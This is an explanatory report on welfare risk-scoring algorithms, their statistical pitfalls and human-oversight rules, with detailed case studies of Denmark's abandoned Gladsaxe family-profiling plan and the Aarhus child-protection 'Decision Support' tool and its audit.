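# Public backlash against failed welfare algorithms and what it did to later oversight

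## What is a welfare risk score, and what would lasting oversight of one look like?

Welfare risk scoring is the use of computers to rank benefit claimants or families by how likely some unwanted outcome is, usually fraud or child neglect. It has been common among governments since the mid-2010s. Officials use the ranking to choose whose bank statements to check or which family to visit. Several governments stopped such systems after press exposure, court rulings or parliamentary inquiries. The two best-known cases are a plan by the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe to profile families, which collapsed before anyone used it, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which a risk model and strict benefit rules ruined thousands of families. It is less clear whether the scandals produced lasting checks or whether the same work carried on in forms that are harder to see.

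An agency with tens of thousands of claimants cannot investigate them all. Without a risk score, it has to pick cases at random, follow tip-offs or trust the instincts of its staff, who have their own prejudices. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that algorithms can make policy predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants, but finds that the ones governments use tend to be full of errors and biases.

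### How a score comes about

A risk score is a number or category that a system gives a person or family to rank how likely an outcome is. The system bases it on records the agency holds or obtains from other agencies. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores calls to the child-protection hotline. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), its developers combined demographic data, welfare histories, criminal justice records and behavioural health information on everyone a call concerned, not only the child.

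The designers then have to choose what to predict. They use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they cannot measure directly. According to *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), nobody can observe the risk of future maltreatment, so developers train child-welfare models on events such as a new call about the child or a placement in foster care. Allegheny's tool uses both. But the child-protection system decides on placements, and calls depend on who is watching the family, so the tool partly predicts the behaviour of officials and neighbours. Fraud models have a similar problem. The Dutch tax authority's model scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), but inaccurate applications are not necessarily fraudulent.

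A risk score also needs risk indicators, which are the recorded facts that go into it, and a weight for each. Officials can set the weights by hand. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, did this from 2012 to 2023 to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three indicators: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher, on a scale from 0 to 180.

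A trained model gets its weights from past cases. Rotterdam used one on its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 and later gave reporters the model file and code. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, found that the training data consisted of people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The model's 315 inputs included language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It had 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions about the person, and each new tree was fitted to reduce the errors of the trees before it. The trees' results were added up and rescaled to give a score between 0 and 1. The people in the training data were not representative of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so the model could treat patterns in whom the city had chosen to investigate as patterns of fraud.

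A simple points system, like a trained model, can use a proxy by accident, when a neutral-looking fact such as a postcode is correlated with ethnicity. DUO's three indicators did not include origin, but Holstege and colleagues found large differences when they grouped the students of 2014 by those indicators. In the group with the highest risk scores, the system had rated half the students "high risk", and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the group with the lowest scores, all of them university students, the figures were 3% and 10%.

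Finally, somebody sets a cut-off. At DUO, 60 points or more meant "high risk". Rotterdam ranked everyone and referred people from the top tenth for investigation, about 1,000 in an average year. With a points threshold, the number of people flagged can vary, but a top-tenth rule fixes it in advance and flags people even if nobody is cheating. In Allegheny, the hotline worker sees a score from 1 to 20. It is the highest result for any child in the call on either of the two predictions, so one child's record can set the score for the whole family. An official then decides whether to act.

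Some systems that harm claimants don't score them by risk. For example, a program may use a fixed formula to work out a benefit from declared income and demand back any excess. If the formula is wrong, it is wrong for everyone in the same position. The law may treat such a program differently from one that evaluates people. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says that a system makes a decision of its own only if it evaluates personal information. A system that only applies a rule a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, does not.

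### What a flag is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 200 of them (2%) are committing fraud. A model flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The model flags 1,140 people, of whom 160, or 14%, are fraudulent. The other 980 are false positives, people whom the system flags although they do not have the problem it looks for. The cause is the low rate of fraud, which statisticians call the base rate: 10% of a very large honest group is far more people than 80% of a very small dishonest one. In general, the share of flags that are right is

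(base rate × share of fraud caught) ÷ (base rate × share of fraud caught + honest share × share wrongly flagged),

which here is 0.016 ÷ 0.114.

The model's flags find fraud seven times as often as picking claimants at random, which would find it 2% of the time. The authority could truthfully say that the model classifies about 90% of claimants correctly, but that figure means little, since a system that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of them. Moon and colleagues found the same problem when predicting outcomes for real families. Their best model built on standard risk assessments was 86.4% accurate overall, but it identified only 16.7% of the cases in which a child did not go back to the birth parents.

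Raising the cut-off makes each flag more likely to be right, but the system misses more fraud. If a stricter version wrongly flagged only 1% of honest claimants but caught 40% of fraudulent ones, it would flag 178 people, 80 of them correctly, and miss 120 fraudulent claimants instead of 40. Real systems can be much weaker than this invented one. Rotterdam's own evaluation found its model only 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If that figure describes how often a flag was right, the same model would be right about 3% of the time in the invented population.

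In practice, an authority can usually fill in only the left-hand column of the table, because it seldom learns the truth about people it doesn't investigate. Holstege and colleagues had DUO's scores for 298,882 students, but outcomes for only the 3,179 whose cases the agency had reviewed by hand.

The same model, with the same error rate and cut-off, can do very different amounts of harm depending on how the authority treats the 980 honest people it flagged. Suppose the authority sends all 1,140 flagged people a letter asking for a recent bank statement and closes each file when the statement arrives. Most of the 980 lose an hour, though someone who has moved house or cannot read the letter may lose more. If the authority instead stops payments until an investigator has time for the case, the 980 may miss their rent. If it treats each flag as proof and demands money back, it creates 980 false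 debts. In Rotterdam, some flagged people had to hand over documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. People could lose part or all of their benefit over small errors that came to light.

The same arithmetic applies to child protection, but the stakes are different. A needless visit can frighten a family and stay on its file, while a missed case can leave a child in danger. Setting a cut-off means deciding how many false positives to tolerate, which is a political judgment even if nobody has discussed it.

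### When "a human decides"

Authorities usually answer such worries by pointing out that their systems are decision support, meaning that an official is supposed to weigh the output and make the final decision. An automated decision, by contrast, is one that affects a person and that a system makes without real human judgment. Much of the law depends on this distinction. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that 20 of them restrict only "solely" automated decisions. Read literally, such a restriction does not apply if an official approves the output with a click, even without reviewing it.

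Regulators interpret human involvement more strictly. For the ICO, it counts only if the reviewer looks at the case before the decision takes effect, understands the system's limits, considers the relevant facts and has the authority to change the outcome. This has to happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough. When the ICO looked at automated recruitment tools, most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions. But its *Meaningful human involvement* describes managers who read the answers of candidates with a green rating and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The red-rated candidates therefore got an automated decision, even though the same manager gave green-rated candidates a human one. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) concludes more generally that a person who must click "approve" every time, but does so without judgment, is not an overseer.

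Even a conscientious official may be a weak safeguard. People tend to lean on automated advice and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow the advice of a system that discriminated as that of one programmed to be fair. However, Green also cites an evaluation in which Allegheny's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. An official will probably follow the score if they have ten minutes per file and must explain their decision only when they depart from it.

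It also matters which cases the official sees. In the invented example, reviewers open 1,140 files and never the other 8,860, so they can clear an honest claimant but cannot notice a case the score missed. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight in public services generally depends partly on which outputs reach the people doing it, based on a small experiment that did not test reviewers themselves.

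### Stopping, pausing and repairing

After a scandal, an authority may announce that it has "stopped" a system, which can mean several different things. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines abandonment as a decision by those with power over a system to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its harms or potential harms. A plan that never went live can therefore also be abandoned. Of the 40 campaigns against algorithms in the study, 24 had ended in abandonment.

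Repairing a system means changing part of it, for instance by dropping an indicator or moving the cut-off. This assumes that the task is sound and the tool faulty, which critics of welfare profiling often dispute. An authority can also pause a system, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether it will return. Rotterdam put its model "on hold" in 2021 while it worked on an update, and later explained that internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. Another option is to run a system in shadow mode, on real cases but without letting the output affect decisions, so that the authority can count false positives before they harm anyone.

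Governments still want to find fraud or neglect early after they abandon a system, so the same function can return under another name, supplier, rule or agency. We call this re-emergence.

### Four tests of lasting oversight

In this report, lasting oversight means checks that are binding, staffed, enforced, and broad enough to cover new systems as well as the discredited one. This definition is used to judge what each country did next, and it does not come from any statute or standard.

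A check is binding if an authority that skips it breaks a law or an order. A voluntary check can go unused, as one did in Rotterdam. The city's code included a script that tested whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but its handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Algorithm registers, which are public lists in which authorities describe the algorithms they use, can also be mandatory or voluntary, as can impact assessments, which are documented reviews of a system's risks to people's rights. Green proposes a much stricter rule than most governments have. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

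Oversight needs staff with the time, skill and access to examine a system. DUO's points system ran for more than ten years before anyone noticed its effect on students with a migration background, and Holstege and colleagues blame inadequate oversight in the Netherlands partly on limited enforcement capacity. Their audit needed data from DUO and figures on students' origins from the national statistics office, and an ordinary claimant could have obtained neither. *Beyond accuracy* recommends that public bodies record who can scrutinise an assessment and what triggers action, which would at least show when a post is vacant.

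Whether an oversight measure covers new systems depends largely on its definitions. A ban on one named model does not apply to its successor. Rules written for machine learning may not cover a system that uses three indicators set by hand. Rules on solely automated decisions do not cover most tools that help a person decide, and rules on risk scores do not cover a faulty calculation that doesn't rank people.

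Enforcement is the hardest of the four tests to judge, because a regulator's inaction can mean either that authorities comply or that nobody is checking. Better evidence is a fine, a system halted by a regulator or court, or past decisions that an authority had to reopen. None of the tests requires a government to stop using risk scores. The backlash would count as a success if a score stayed in use under checks that met all four, but not if a government abandoned its system and put nothing in its place.

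## Why did Denmark's Gladsaxe plan to profile families collapse before it was used?

Gladsaxe, a fairly well-off municipality of about 70,000 people on the edge of Copenhagen, has had Social Democratic mayors for more than a hundred years. Between 2016 and January 2019, its officials worked on a model that would search municipal records for small children at risk of serious problems so that staff could offer their parents help early, but they never finished it.

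The most detailed account is Kristensen's (2022) *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* ("Why the Gladsaxe model failed"). Kristensen, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, read the municipality's files and interviewed 13 insiders: four local politicians from different parties, four directors and five specialist staff. The municipality itself found the documents he asked for. The account is therefore strong on dates and officials' thinking but weaker on the critics, for whom he relied on press articles.

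### Children found too late

In the spring of 2016 the family department noticed that children who were not thriving often came to its attention only at the age of eight to twelve. A review of cases showed that several departments had each seen signs of trouble earlier, but nobody had put them together. Danish child-protection staff usually learn about a child when a professional or a private citizen sends them a notification of concern, and by then the child often has symptoms. *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, Ratner and Schrøder's study of the four Danish attempts to build algorithms for this work, includes an example from the head of child protection. The employment service is often the first to hear that a long-term unemployed woman is pregnant, but it had no routine for passing that on.

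In June 2016 the council's committee for children and education approved an early-help strategy called "Families that succeed". Most of what followed was conventional, such as a support team for parents and better detection of problems in daycare, but one project was to use data. The municipality had recently hired a director for children and culture with experience of data-driven management, and its chief executive also favoured this approach. In an April 2017 talk, *Den datadrevne vej til social balance i udsatte boligområder* ("The data-driven path to social balance in deprived housing areas"), Rasmussen (2017) argued for linking data across departments to make prevention more effective.

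Danish law restricted the sharing of sensitive information between departments, but in October 2016 the government had made Gladsaxe a "free municipality", which allowed it to request exemptions from national law for experiments. According to VIVE, Denmark's national research centre for welfare, the scheme was meant to produce knowledge that would make municipalities simpler and more efficient to run. A working group spent the spring of 2017 on the legal questions, the available data and early talks with the ministry. In September 2017 the council approved a draft application by 24 votes to 1. Councillors later told Kristensen that they had concentrated on the project's purpose and had not fully grasped the new methods or their consequences.

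### What the model was meant to do

In its application of 1 November 2017, *Dataunderstøttet tidlig opsporing af udsatte børn* ("Data-supported early detection of vulnerable children"), Gladsaxe Municipality asked for permission to combine personal records across departments without people's consent. The records included parents' unemployment history and missed job-centre interviews, treatment for substance abuse, support for mental illness or disability, missed appointments with the dentist or health visitor, earlier notifications of concern, and whether a child was looked after at home instead of in daycare. They also included nationality, citizenship and paternity. Some of the records went back to 2012.

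Officials then picked 44 of these facts as possible risk indicators for children aged 0 to 6, based on the research literature, a review of ten case files and staff suggestions. One was whether a child had received support from the municipality's educational psychologists.

Officials planned to use a decision tree to work out which candidate indicators mattered. A program would take the records of all the children in the age group, divided into those who counted as vulnerable and a control group of all the others. It would test the indicators one by one and choose the question that best separated the two groups, for example whether a parent had been in treatment for substance abuse. It would then look for the next best question within each resulting group, and so on. Each branch would end in a group of children with similar answers, and the share of vulnerable children in that group would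 be the estimated risk for any child who landed in it. Kristensen reports that officials chose this method because they could follow the intermediate steps, which is much harder with Rotterdam's 500 trees.

The model was meant to support staff decisions. A staff member would have reviewed each family it picked out and either deleted the file or written to the parents for consent. If the parents agreed, staff would have opened a case, studied it properly and perhaps offered help, which the family could turn down. If the parents refused, staff would have deleted the file.

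The municipality would therefore have asked for consent before opening a case, but after most of the data processing. By the time it sent a letter, it would have joined the records of every family with small children, ranked the families, and had an official make a first assessment of those at the top. The officials knew this was the legally difficult part. In a flow chart in the application, they marked the point where data used for statistics became a basis for the authority's dealings with a particular family, and noted that the law did not currently allow that step.

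Gladsaxe officials also thought they had a good answer to worries about privacy. In a 2018 presentation, they drew the model as a "statistical black hole" that took in everyone's data and let out only the few families who might need help. The head of child protection told Ratner and Schrøder that neither she nor other employees could look inside. That didn't quite match the municipality's application, which said two permanent analysts would process the data. The argument also assumes that a family is under surveillance only once a caseworker learns its name. Many critics thought surveillance began when the municipality combined the records.

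### From a local trial to a national plan

In December 2017 the Ministry for Economic Affairs and the Interior turned the application down. According to Ratner and Schrøder, officials there liked the idea so much that they wanted to change the law for everybody instead of exempting one municipality. They pointed to a data protection bill then before parliament. A data scientist on the Gladsaxe team said the team was surprised that the ministry did not want a test in one place first.

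The refusal probably did more damage than it seemed to at the time. Gladsaxe had asked to run and evaluate a trial in one municipality, from the summer of 2018 until July 2020. The two other municipalities in its network, Guldborgsund and Ikast-Brande, supported the project but had said they could not take part for the time being. The ministry's alternative would have opened the way for all 98 municipalities to use a model that nobody had built yet.

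On 1 March 2018 the government published its plan for "a Denmark without parallel societies", aimed at housing areas it officially called "ghettos". The plan referred to Gladsaxe's application. As Ratner and Schrøder quote it, one purpose was to find children whose parents came from countries with "other parenting traditions where violence is legal". A tool that Gladsaxe had described as help for any family in difficulty was now part of immigration policy.

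The press had picked up the story a few days earlier, through the news agency Ritzau. On 3 March the newspaper *Politiken* ran a headline saying that the government wanted to monitor all the country's families with children and hand out points. Other commentators compared the project to Orwell's *1984*, East Germany and China. Most objected to the surveillance, the lack of transparency, the risk of data misuse and the weak position of the families, but not to finding vulnerable children earlier. There were exceptions, including a former head of the national children's council, who thought the authorities should go further in using data.

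Gladsaxe officials briefed the council at a seminar that month and followed up by email. Councillors were worried and asked questions, but nobody proposed stopping the project, and the officials kept working on the model until November.

### Was it a points system?

Many people remember the case for the points. AlgorithmWatch's *Denmark*, a research and advocacy group's survey of automated decision-making in the country, describes the Gladsaxe model as a points-based system. Citing *Politiken*, it lists 3,000 points for parental mental health, 1,000 for a missed medical appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment. Kristensen writes that there was no points system and that the press had misunderstood the model.

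The application is the best evidence on whether the model used points, because Gladsaxe wrote it four months before the press storm and could not have tailored it to answer the critics. It contains no points. It does describe "ranked" risk indicators and says a family would typically come up only if at least two significant indicators applied to it. A reader could easily turn that into a points system, since counting indicators amounts to giving each one a point. But the application does not include the weights that AlgorithmWatch lists, and the decision tree that officials worked on in 2018 would not have used any.

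It is unclear where the figures came from. Kristensen blames misunderstandings that spread because the municipality had no communication plan, but he does not trace the numbers to a source, and they are rather specific for a misunderstanding. They could have come from an early sketch, since the director for children and culture told Kristensen that the model changed along the way. They could also have been somebody's example of how the government's plan might work, since *Politiken*'s headline was about the government and not Gladsaxe. Neither the application nor Kristensen's study contains evidence for either explanation. The list does not describe the model Gladsaxe applied to use, so it would be wrong to cite it as that model's weights.

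AlgorithmWatch reports that the data protection authorities denied Gladsaxe permission. In Kristensen's timeline, however, the ministry refused, and the data protection authority appears only later, when the municipality had to report a theft.

A week into the backlash, Gladsaxe officials were telling the news site Altinget that the model was not a points system. That was true, but it helps their case less than they seem to have hoped. The decision tree would have produced a percentage for each group of children, and a percentage used to decide which families to look at is a risk score too. A family could still have ended up near the top because of unemployment and missed dental appointments. No official would have chosen how much those facts counted, as somebody does in a points system, so there would have been nobody to ask about the weighting.

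### The stolen computers

In the spring and summer of 2018, the officials had some reason for hope. Parliament passed the data protection act in May without the opening the government had intended, but a new law on coordinated plans for citizens seemed to offer another legal route. The minister for children and social affairs, Mai Mercado, backed the project at a parliamentary hearing in June, and her staff visited Gladsaxe in August to discuss whether at least parts of it could go ahead. By autumn, though, the administration was giving priority to its conventional projects for families.

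On 3 December 2018 thieves took four computers from the town hall, one of which held a spreadsheet of confidential information, including about 20,000 personal identity numbers. Danes need these numbers for almost everything, from health care to bank accounts. The spreadsheet had no direct connection with the profiling project, but newspapers linked the two. On 14 December Christina Egelund of Liberal Alliance, one of the parties in the government, withdrew her support for the project, which left it without the backing of parliament.

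The steering group put the project on hold in January 2019. No court or regulator had ruled on the model, and the council never voted to end the project. In April, after a review by the consultancy PwC, the council's finance committee agreed to pay for seven more full-time posts in information security. These posts addressed the problem of stolen laptops, not profiling.

### Why it collapsed

The simplest explanation is that Gladsaxe never had the legal right to run the model. It needed either an exemption or a new law and got neither. The other factors mattered because they affected its chances of getting either.

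Kristensen puts much of the blame on the distance between officials and politicians. The council had properly approved the project, and the formal division of labour was normal, with politicians setting the goals and officials choosing the methods. But the method was the controversial part. When the backlash came, several councillors did not feel able to explain the model, let alone defend it. The chair of the children's committee told Kristensen that somebody had to explain to politicians, including the chair, what artificial intelligence was and what it did. The mayor said that politicians should have been involved earlier, on the political questions if not the technical ones.

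The families who would have been profiled had no say in the plan. Officials contacted professional organisations late and never contacted residents, because they saw the project as an idea that was not ready to show to anyone. That is understandable from their position, but Gladsaxe had already asked for the power to combine people's records without consent. It should have asked residents about that before applying, when the principle was clear even if the model was still vague.

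The link to immigration policy was partly bad luck. Kristensen writes that Gladsaxe became part of the national debate on integration without meaning to, and nothing in the application suggests that officials wanted to single out minorities. But the municipality's own list of data included nationality and citizenship, and its chief executive had been promoting data-linking as a way to improve deprived housing areas almost a year before the government's plan. The government was looking for a tool to use in such areas, and it did not have to distort the project much to make it fit.

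The computer theft came last, and its role is easy to overstate. By then, the data protection act had already failed to provide a legal basis for the project, and officials had begun to put their time elsewhere. The theft did destroy the project's remaining support in parliament. It also confirmed critics' fear that the municipality could not be trusted with a large pool of sensitive data, because the stolen computer held a spreadsheet of such data.

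Kristensen's study also suggests "algorithm aversion" as an explanation. In psychology experiments, people may trust an algorithm less than a human even when they know that the algorithm predicts better. Some of the people he interviewed thought that the word "algorithm" alone had frightened politicians. That may be so, but the experiments are a poor match for this case because their participants had evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Nobody in Gladsaxe had such evidence, so being sceptical of the untested model was not a bias.

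His advice to other municipalities is to involve politicians early, make sure they understand the technology, win broad support and be careful with language. This is sensible, but it assumes that the project failed mainly because of how officials handled it. Better communication would have cleared up the confusion about the points, but the municipality would still have wanted to join records without consent, which is what many people objected to.

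### The cost of not using the data

The officials never accepted that stopping was the ethically safe choice. At a public debate in 2019, the man who had been chief executive during the project spoke of a "double ethics": using the data the municipality held on its citizens raised ethical questions, but so did leaving it unused. The officials had serious reasons for this view. The municipality's own review showed that children had gone for years without help while different departments each held part of the relevant information. In the application, officials cited Danish and American research that help in the first years of life does more good than later help. If all this is right, choosing not to connect the records will harm some children. Denmark had already seen several notorious abuse cases in which the authorities failed to protect children.

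One reply, from a councillor whom Kristensen interviewed, was that if health visitors had to record facts for a risk model as well as help new parents, some parents might turn them away for fear of being categorized. These could be the parents who most need the visit, and their children would then lose help they would otherwise have had.

Gladsaxe had accepted much the same reasoning in another context. On the day of the profiling application, it also joined Guldborgsund and Ikast-Brande in applying to drop psychologists' duty to keep records when they only give advice. The three municipalities argued that it was crucial for a family not to become "a case", and that registering families in a separate system went against the open and equal relationship that early help depended on. They did not mention that the profiling project would register far more families, and without the families' knowledge.

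The model was probably not the only way to reach these children, either. The director for children and culture told Kristensen that four family-support workers were already contacting parents in the situation the model was designed to find. They had helped several hundred families, and according to the director nobody had said no. The director meant this as proof that the municipality could handle the conversations that would follow a flag, but it also suggests that staff could find many such families without profiling everyone. If the problem was that the employment service didn't pass on what it knew about a pregnant client, a rule for asking her permission to share it would have been a much smaller step.

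The officials could fairly respond that such methods find families that somebody notices, but nobody had noticed the children in their review in time. This is the strongest point in favour of the model, but it counts only if the model would have found those children.

### What nobody knows about its accuracy

Nobody can say whether the model would have worked, because it never reached a finished version that anyone could test. There is no error rate, count of false positives or comparison with the judgment of staff. In its application, the municipality said it had already identified indicators that explained a "substantial" part of the differences in how well children were doing, but it gave no figures. According to its timetable, it was still collecting and joining the data. Kristensen notes problems with access to the data, their quality and how far back they went.

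The short span of the records may have been a worse problem than it sounds. The officials wanted to find small children whose problems would otherwise come to light at the age of eight to twelve. Training a model to do this requires records that follow children from their first years to the age when someone discovers their problems. The records began in 2012 at the earliest, so a child born that year was only six in 2018. Among the youngest children, those the municipality had overlooked would have been in the control group, labelled as fine. The model would therefore have learned to recognise the kind of child staff already noticed rather than the overlooked children the project was meant to find.

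Gladsaxe also had few children whose data could train a model. In a hypothetical example with 5,000 children under seven, 4% of them, or 200, might count as vulnerable. After a few questions, the decision tree would have split the children into groups of perhaps 20. If five children in a group are vulnerable, the estimated risk is 25%, and one more makes it 30%. Officials talked to Statistics Denmark about improving the model, and national data might have helped with this problem, but the talks did not get far enough to establish whether it would.

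Even a trial would have left gaps in the evidence on the model's accuracy. Staff would not have seen the children the model missed, and they planned to delete the file of any family that refused consent. Deleting the files would have protected those families, but it would also have made it hard to count how many letters had gone to parents who did not need one.

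## What happened to welfare profiling in Denmark after Gladsaxe?

Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection continued after the Gladsaxe project failed. A research team was already working on another model, and two more municipalities began projects in 2019. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four attempts, made between 2017 and 2022, using 39 interviews, 63 documents and 45 media articles. None went further than design, research or limited trials, and with each public controversy the people running the remaining projects gave the algorithm a smaller role.

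The national benefits agency kept using algorithms to look for fraud among benefit claimants, and in 2026 the government drafted a law that would give public authorities a general permission to use AI on personal records.

### A score for every notification

Danish municipalities received 97,288 notifications of concern about children in 2015 and 138,099 in 2021. Social workers must make a first assessment of each one within 24 hours. Researchers at Aarhus University and VIA University College wanted to find out whether a statistical model could help. Unlike Gladsaxe's model, their tool, Decision Support, would score a child only after somebody reported a concern, and it would use only data social workers could already lawfully see.

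Much of what outsiders know about the tool comes from *Failing Our Youngest*, an audit by Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024). They obtained the formula, but not the training data, through a freedom of information request. The developers declined to share the code or the evaluation results.

The developers started with about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. They had no direct record of maltreatment, so they counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days, the authorities placed the child outside the home, received a severe notification or started a preventive measure. Preventive measures under Danish law range from a place in a youth club to foster care, and the auditors could not establish which ones the developers had counted.

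From roughly 300 candidate variables, a statistical method that drops those adding little to the prediction kept nine. They covered the child's age, the number and type of notifications, and earlier interventions and placements. The tool combined them as follows:

raw score = 0.1175 + the sum, over the nine variables, of weight × (child's value − average value) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much a value typically varies between children, so dividing by it puts ages and counts on the same scale. For age the term is 0.0541 × (age − 9.63) ÷ 4.83, so each extra year adds about 0.011 to the score. Dividing another variable's effect by 0.011 converts it to the equivalent number of years of age.

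| Fact about the child | Added to raw score | Same as this many years of age |
|---|---|---|
| One notification in the past 90 days | 0.044 | 4 |
| Notification that the child committed a crime | 0.060 | 5 |
| Notification of a parent's substance abuse | 0.102 | 9 |
| Notification of physical or sexual abuse | 0.148 | 13 |

The tool converted the raw score into a number from 1 to 10, which social workers saw on a scale from green to red. The developers set the limits so that each number covered a tenth of the predictions. A 10 therefore meant that a child's score was in the highest tenth, not that the child was almost certainly in danger. The lowest raw score that counted as a 10 was about 0.24. In this kind of regression, the raw score is a rough estimate of the chance of the predicted event, so by the tool's own estimate, about three in four children who only just scored a 10 would not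 have met any of the three criteria.

### The pilot in Silkeborg and Hjørring

Social workers in these two municipalities tried the tool on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019, while the Gladsaxe project was failing. They scored each child themselves, then saw the tool's score and could revise their own, which they did in 21% of cases. In one case, a social worker gave a 4 to a sixteen-year-old reported for a crime, then raised it to 8 after seeing the tool's score of 10. Nobody outside the case can tell whether the change was a correction or automation bias.

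In another case, somebody had reported suspected neglect of a two-year-old. The social worker scored the case 9 and the tool scored it 1, and the social worker kept the 9.

The formula helps to explain the score of 1. Hansen and colleagues point out that the score would have been at least 2 if the tool had counted anything except the child's age. So the tool seems to have ignored the notification that the social worker was reading. Its variables cover the number of *prior* notifications, and a new one apparently mattered only if it concerned a crime, abuse or a parent's substance abuse. A first report of neglect would then have had no effect on the score, however alarming it was. This would also make the tool worse than the auditors' own simulations suggest. The auditors calculated a 6 for a newborn reported because of a parent's substance abuse, assuming that the report also counted as a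 notification. Without that assumption, the formula gives a 4.

The researchers did not tell parents or children that an algorithm was assessing their case. According to the project documents, asking for consent would have made the tool unusable, and social workers had a legal duty to assess notifications anyway.

Accounts differ on how widely Decision Support was used. The summary of Hansen and colleagues' audit mentions its "adoption" and "critical role", which suggests routine use, but the body describes only the pilot. A 2023 policy brief from the Crown Princess Mary Center at the University of Copenhagen, written by two of the auditors and a colleague, also describes only the pilot. Ratner and Schrøder write that the team ended up not testing its algorithm in practice, but also mention a first test in two municipalities. The accounts are consistent if the first version ran on 208 real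 cases and the second on none.

### Bias, legality and retreat

In January 2020 the technology magazine *Version2* linked the project to Gladsaxe, and critics on social media attacked the idea of using algorithms in child protection. Then the online magazine *Zetland*, with help from a science student, found that the tool treated neglect as more severe the older the child was. According to Ratner and Schrøder, one possible cause is that schools send more notifications than daycare institutions do, so the training data contained more schoolchildren for reasons unrelated to how they were treated.

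The researchers joined the debate and explained what they had done. They marked their earlier reports as expired and began to describe the project less as a tool for social workers and more as research into whether such tools were a good idea. They also built a second version. *Citizens' data afterlives* (Ratner and Thylstrup, 2024) reports that the team trained it on all 173,044 notifications registered nationally between April 2016 and December 2017, which concerned 90,644 children. Its only proxy for maltreatment was placement outside the home within a year. This removed the youth clubs from the definition, but social workers still played a large part in producing the outcome the model was learning to predict.

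In the summer of 2021 a scholar of social and administrative law argued publicly that testing the tool on real cases was illegal, because social workers must consider which information they need to collect for each child, and a model that always takes the same data leaves no room for this. The researchers asked the state attorney, who had approved the project, to review it again. The state attorney confirmed the approval in March 2022.

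The team stopped anyway. The approval depended partly on agreement in the field, and the project manager did not think there was any. She also told Ratner and Schrøder that the team did not want to face the same criticism again. From then on, the researchers planned to use the tool only in workshops, where child-protection staff would assess artificial cases.

The researchers clearly abandoned live testing because of criticism. No regulator or court had stopped them, and their official legal adviser had told them they could continue. A team less concerned about criticism might well have done so.

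### What the 2024 audit adds

The team had already paused further pilots by the time Hansen and colleagues published their audit. The audit still matters because it is the closest thing to an independent check on any of the four projects. Its findings on how the formula treats different children are strong, since anyone can verify them by putting numbers into the formula, but its findings on accuracy are weaker because the auditors had no cases to test the tool on.

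The developers had reported an AUC of about 0.75 for an earlier version. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen child who had the outcome above a randomly chosen one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hansen and colleagues think the real performance was lower because information about the test cases leaked into training. The developers had calculated averages and standard deviations from all their records before setting aside 30% for testing. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which similar flaws inflated the AUC by up to 0.35.

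It was a mistake, but it seems unlikely to have had an effect of that size here, because leaving out 30% of 120,000 notifications hardly changes the average age. A more worrying possibility is that the developers split the data by notification and not by child. Several notifications can concern the same child, so some children would have been in both groups, and the model could have looked better at predicting than it was.

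The auditors also worry that AUC can make a model look better than it is when one outcome is much more common than the other. They estimate from public figures on notifications and preventive measures that roughly 70% of the children could have counted as maltreated. The formula suggests about 12%, because the constant in a regression with variables standardised like this is close to the share of cases with the outcome. The developers must then have used a much narrower list of preventive measures than the auditors feared. The outcomes would still be imbalanced, but with maltreatment as the less common one.

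Some of the inconsistencies the auditors found are less serious than they look. For example, they note that a foster care placement in the past year lowers the score, while one in the past five years raises it. But the first effect is almost zero, and a placement in the past year counts under both headings, so it still raises the score overall.

The age effect is serious. A child with no history gets a 1 at birth and an 8 at 17, and everyone over 13 gets at least a 6. According to the auditors, a 17-year-old with no history scores the same as a one-year-old reported for physical or sexual abuse. Hansen and colleagues found no research to suggest that teenagers are in so much more danger. Age does predict the outcomes the developers chose, because older children have more notifications and many more placements, but this is an argument against choosing those outcomes. A baby cannot tell a teacher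 what is happening at home, so a tool that learns from reports will score an unreported baby as low risk.

The proxies may also penalise poor families. Some preventive measures are practical help at home, which wealthier parents can buy without appearing in any register. Hansen and colleagues found that poorer municipalities used more preventive measures, with a correlation of 0.48. They could not show that this affected the scores, but the developers reported that the second version's predictions were very skewed by social class.

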